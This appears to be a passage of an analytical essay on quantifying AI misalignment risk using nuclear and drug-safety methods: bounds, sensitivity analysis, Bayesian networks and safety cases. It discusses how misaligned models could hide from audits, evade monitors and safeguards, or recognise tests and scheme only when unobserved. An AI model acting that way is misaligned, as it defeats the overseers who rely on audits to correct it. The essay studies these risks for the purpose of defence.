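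Anthropic has also published some evidence about the safeguards themselves. One of its monitors flagged 96% of a set of conversations in which models had secretly pursued a side task, even though researchers had selected the stealthier ones. It flagged only 72% of a set of artificial passages of misaligned reasoning. If every flag led someone to prevent the harm in time, these rates would imply unmitigated fractions of 0.04 and 0.28. But after the monitor flags a case, further software filters it, and researchers review only around 50 cases a week by hand. The developer in the example should therefore test the whole process, from the first flag to somebody stopping the model, using planted models that have already passed its audit.

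### Bounds and distributions

The risk is 0.11 in a million with every input at its most favourable value, and 24,000 in a million, or 2.4%, with every input at its least favourable. The upper bound is more than 200,000 times the lower one. The limit lies between the two, so the developer, which has the burden of proof in a safety case, has not shown that the model meets it.

To bring the upper bound below the limit, the developer would have to narrow the range of at least one input besides the most influential one, the chance of catastrophe. Even if it could prove that this chance was at the bottom of its range, 0.001, the upper bound would still be 240 in a million.

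Unlike the bounds, a probabilistic sensitivity analysis would show how likely the extreme combinations are. Suppose the developer treats all detection rates in the range as equally likely, and all orders of magnitude as equally likely for the prior, the chance of catastrophe and the unmitigated fraction. If the inputs are independent, the risk is below the limit in nearly 60% of runs. But the mean risk is about 330 in a million, more than three times the limit, because a minority of runs have very high risks. A regulator that compares means with limits, as the US nuclear regulator does, would refuse this model even though the central estimate is below the limit.

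These figures depend on distributions that nobody has any evidence for. If the developer keeps the same ranges but treats all values of each input as equally likely, the mean is six times as high, at about 2,000 in a million. A reader who sees only "60% likely to meet the limit" can't tell that another equally arbitrary choice would give a very different answer, or that the simulation assumed the safeguards were independent of the audit. If the developer reports a simulation at all, it should put the bounds and the dependent case next to it.

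### A specimen statement

Barrett and colleagues describe two ways to write the main claim of a safety case. A developer can make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no risk, and accept lower confidence in it, or claim only that the probability of a given harm is below some figure, which is easier to support. The specimen below uses the second kind of claim and states that the evidence does not yet support it. Barrett and colleagues also recommend showing confidence visually to executives, who may have little technical background, so a developer could attach the tornado diagram to a statement like this one.

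> **Misalignment risk after audit (illustrative figures)**
>
> The audit found no severe misalignment. Our central estimate of the probability that this model causes a catastrophe while in use is 49 in a million, and our limit is 100 in a million. Across the full ranges of our inputs, the estimate runs from 0.1 to 24,000 in a million, so we have not shown that the risk is below the limit. Two inputs rest on judgement alone, and doubling either would bring the risk to about the limit. They are the probability of misalignment before the audit (5%, range 1% to 30%) and the chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it (1%, range 0.1% to 10%). We assume that the audit detects 70% of misaligned models, and the risk exceeds the limit if the true figure is below 38%. Published tests on planted models have given detection rates from 22% to 87%, depending on the model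 and the tools. We also assume that safeguards would stop 70% of the harm from a misaligned model that passed the audit. If such a model could evade all our safeguards, the central estimate would be 160 in a million, above the limit. These figures exclude deliberately engineered misalignment and any route to harm that we have not identified. Before we decide on release, we will run the same audit on 30 planted models, mixed with clean ones, and test our safeguards against the planted models that pass. We will publish the revised estimate whether it rises or falls.

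## Which parts of the practice carry over to misalignment risk

The limit, tornado diagram and bounds in the worked example come from the study of reactors and drugs. AI models differ from both in some ways that could make these methods misleading.

### How an AI model differs from a reactor

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that numerical modelling fails at every stage for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Researchers have no agreed way to divide the path to such an event into steps. They also have no past catastrophes caused by misaligned models from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the inputs.

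Nuclear analysts can estimate how likely an accident is, even if a plant has never had one, by combining the failure rates of the plant's parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers cannot easily break a neural network into parts whose failure rates they could combine. The method works better for the equipment and people around the model. A developer can measure how often its monitor flags planted sabotage and how long its staff take to respond, but the probability that the model is misaligned remains a judgement.

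Analysts also can't list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Nuclear engineers miss failure modes too, and they rely on defence in depth to cover what their calculations leave out. AI developers can also use defence in depth, but their calculations probably leave out more. A September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

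Unlike a pump, a model might behave better because it is being inspected. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies this adversarial element as the one feature of alignment that high-reliability engineering largely does not face. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The same fall could occur if a model had only learned to recognise the tests.

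An analyst can allow for this by calculating what would follow if the model were trying to pass, as in the worked example, where any model that evades the audit is assumed to evade the safeguards too. Researchers can also train models to hide and see whether auditors catch them. Both steps help, but neither makes clean tests as informative as they are for a reactor operator, who can lower the upper bound on the failure rate by running a thousand more trials without a failure. This difference is the most serious because it weakens the evidence that developers can most easily collect.

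AI models also change much faster than nuclear plants. A reactor's owner can refine the same risk analysis for decades, while Anthropic published five ratings of misalignment risk in ten months as its models changed. Much of an analysis can be reused after such a change, including its structure, list of assumptions and audit procedure, but the numbers need fresh evidence each time.

No regulator has published a limit for misalignment risk, though governments could set one without any advance in AI research. Until they do, a developer can publish its own limit or show how its conclusion would change under several different limits. For example, a central estimate of 49 in a million would be within a limit of 100 in a million but exceed one of 10 in a million.

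### Order-of-magnitude bands

Wisakanto and colleagues keep much of the structure of a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but ask for far less precision. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's features under four headings: what it can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm. In a simple misuse scenario, they would multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

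Each scenario gets one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The width of the bands replaces error bars. Team members make separate estimates, compare their assumptions where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate not ruled out in the discussion. They also have to record their evidence for each estimate and how sensitive the estimate is to critical assumptions.

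The overall result is the highest risk level of any scenario, so it can understate the total risk. A nuclear plant's core damage frequency (CDF), by contrast, is the sum over all its accident sequences. If a hundred separate scenarios each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a similar harm, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100, but the reported level is still the one for 1 in 10,000. A careful reader could spot the problem from a second table, which counts the scenarios at each level.

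The tool is a spreadsheet, and the version the paper describes was only starting to get users. Experts from other high-risk fields had reviewed the method, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test how consistent different assessors are. They defend the loss of precision by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for deciding which risks to work on first, but the tool's bands are so wide that they may not separate a risk just below a limit from one just above it.

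### Scenarios and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two other numerical methods. In one, scenario-based estimation, the analyst chooses representative scenarios and estimates how often someone attempts each one, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. Historical data supply a baseline without AI. Experts then look at a model's benchmark scores and judge how much the model would raise each figure. The analyst fits distributions to their answers and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a range for the expected yearly damage.

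SaferAI's work on cyberattacks used this method, with steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody has an equivalent catalogue for loss of control. Experts can also estimate how much AI adds to cyberattacks because criminals attacked computers before they had AI, but misalignment has no earlier rate to use as a baseline.

A Bayesian network can represent one of the main worries in the worked example, that the same skill might defeat both the audit and the safeguards. Suppose 20% of misaligned models are skilled at hiding. A skilled model has a 90% chance of evading the audit and the same chance of evading the safeguards, while for other misaligned models each chance is 15%. Across all misaligned models, each chance is then 30%, which matches the central values in the worked example.

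However, skilled models make up 60% of the misaligned models that pass the audit. The chance that such a model also evades the safeguards is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60%, which is twice the average. This doubles the central estimate of the risk from 49 to 98 in a million, just under the limit of 100.

This small network needs only five probabilities, but there is no historical data for estimating any of them. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as a developer improving its monitor after a model learns to evade it. Proponents have developed the method for AI-enabled cyber threats, so, like scenario-based estimation, it has received more attention for misuse than for misalignment.

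The workshop favoured running several different models side by side. Two models may give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. That may be enough to decide what to do next, but it doesn't help decide whether the risk is below a limit. Models that share an assumption can also all give the same wrong answer.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method associated with the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, starts with the argument in a safety case and adds numbers last. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that existing safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but were struggling with autonomous systems based on machine learning.

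Reviewers check the logic of the argument and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any part of it. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept that some doubt remains. Until then, the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it, including the main one, count as unsupported.

In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the cyber-misuse fragment described earlier. Its main claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. That claim depended on three smaller ones, which they gave invented confidence levels: the developer would detect the attack within a day (60%), revise its safety case within five more days (90%) and shut the system down within another day (80%).

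If the three claims are independent, multiplying them gives 43%. Adding up the doubts instead (40% + 10% + 20% = 70%) leaves at least 30%, even if the claims are not independent. When Barrett and colleagues also included doubts about the reasoning that connects the claims and the evidence, their confidence in the seven-day claim was 20% by multiplication and zero by adding up doubts.

Under both methods, every extra uncertain claim lowers the total confidence. A developer that spells out its assumptions therefore gets a lower confidence figure than one that leaves them unstated. Analysts can correct for this by hand, but the correction is itself a judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems and treating the absolute values with caution, which counts against using them to declare a powerful model safe.

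Barrett and colleagues still found that producing the numbers could improve a safety case. They suggest using rough estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. An estimate can be good enough for this even if nobody would trust it as a measure of risk. They tried the method only on this fragment, with illustrative figures.

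### The case against numbers

A board or a minister may mistake a figure such as 49 in a million for a measurement. Participants in the workshop doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies without using probabilities. They compiled a description of a typical AI company from public documents and looked for weaknesses in its control over the AI agents that write its code. The documents did not identify who could pause or restrict an agent, or who assessed catastrophic risk. They named someone with the authority to expand a deployment but nobody with the authority to cut it back. The documents also described a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which is a long time for a fast agent.

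Companies may have filled some of these gaps without saying so. Where the gaps are real, a company can close them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But this method relies on judgement too, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. The method also can't show whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for systems this uncertain, and they note that safety engineers already accept qualitative arguments. They also see a problem with multiplying probability by severity when the harm could be human extinction. If the analyst treats that harm as infinite, any chance of it gives an infinite risk, so a careful developer and a reckless one get the same result. They suggest using the British rule that risk must be as low as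 reasonably practicable. This is a sensible way to avoid infinities, but it still requires some estimate of how much risk each precaution removes.

Fixed rules and safety margins are another alternative. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm requirements with estimates of probability. OpenAI's rule against live internet access during frontier training is a simple firm requirement. Stronger guarantees are harder to get, because engineers usually prove them from a design they understand, and nobody has such a design for a large neural network. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe.

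*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites nuclear practice in support of looking at the worst cases, and states that nuclear regulators do not judge safety by expected outcomes. That statement is only partly right, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares a mean with its guideline but also requires defence in depth.

A single figure can mislead, as critics say. A range given with thresholds and a list of assumptions is much less open to that objection, because readers can see how easily the conclusion could change. Replacing the figure with words doesn't solve the problem, because "very low" can sound just as authoritative.

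### The elements one by one

| Element of the older practice | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Inventory of assumptions | Yes |
| Threshold analysis | Yes |
| Joint propagation with dependence | With changes |
| Bounds | With changes |
| Published acceptance guideline | No, because nobody has set one |
| Independent review against a standard | The review does, but there is no standard |
| Approval on condition of further data | With changes |

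A developer can list its assumptions without any failure data, so this part of the practice carries over almost intact. The developer has to check the list more often than a plant owner would, though. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and reviewing it when something happens that could undermine it, such as the release of a much more capable model. A fixed timetable could be too slow when models change quickly. In their checklist for finding defeaters, Barrett and colleagues encourage developers to look beyond familiar risks. One of their examples is a safety case that includes at least one threat missing from the literature.

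Threshold analysis carries over because it is one of the few ways to check a model when there are no outcomes to test it against. If a large change in an input hardly moves the result, an error in that input matters less. But a result can be very stable and still be wrong if the model leaves out the most dangerous scenario.

Joint propagation needs simpler models than nuclear analysts use, because the number of input pairs that could be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and rarely justify it, although a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. A developer would do better to model one or two shared causes explicitly, as in the network above, than to simulate dozens of inputs as if they were unrelated. Any mean or percentile from the simulation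 should come with the distributions that produced it.

Bounds carry over for the inputs but not for the total risk. The upper figure in the worked example, 24,000 in a million, covers only the routes to harm that the developer listed. A report should call it an upper bound for those routes only, because the risk from unlisted routes could be larger.

Safety cases for misalignment risk have no published guideline to borrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance partly in numbers and at zero on whether it does so fully. Touzet and colleagues describe one way to fill this gap, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews similar proposals, including one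 that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below such limits.

A regulator would also have to decide what the limit applies to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can seem safe or dangerous depending on which event is assigned a probability. Suppose each conversation has a one in a billion chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. If people have a billion conversations in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is 63%. Nuclear regulators use reactor-years, which are easy to count. For misalignment, a limit per model per year would be better than a limit per conversation, because copies of a model share its goals, so their failures would not be independent.

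Outside review is useful even without a standard. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile-defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. But Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of settled requirements one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases.

Independence is also hard to secure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes research that found many early "external" audits were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and having a regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop added that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

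Approval on condition of further data needs the most adaptation. NICE can wait up to five years for evidence about a drug, but by then an AI model would be long out of date. The conditions should therefore require evidence that also applies to the next model, such as how often the audit catches planted misalignment and how much of the model's activity the monitors cover. A regulator would have to make this compulsory, because monitoring after release is still largely voluntary and unstandardised.

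Waiting for data can be far more dangerous with an AI model than with a drug whose main uncertainty is its value for money, because the first clear evidence of misalignment could be a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can't be confident of detecting a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so monitoring leaves a risk that is hard to assess. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Conditional approval therefore makes sense only while the developer can withdraw the model, and only for uses in which a misaligned model could do limited harm.
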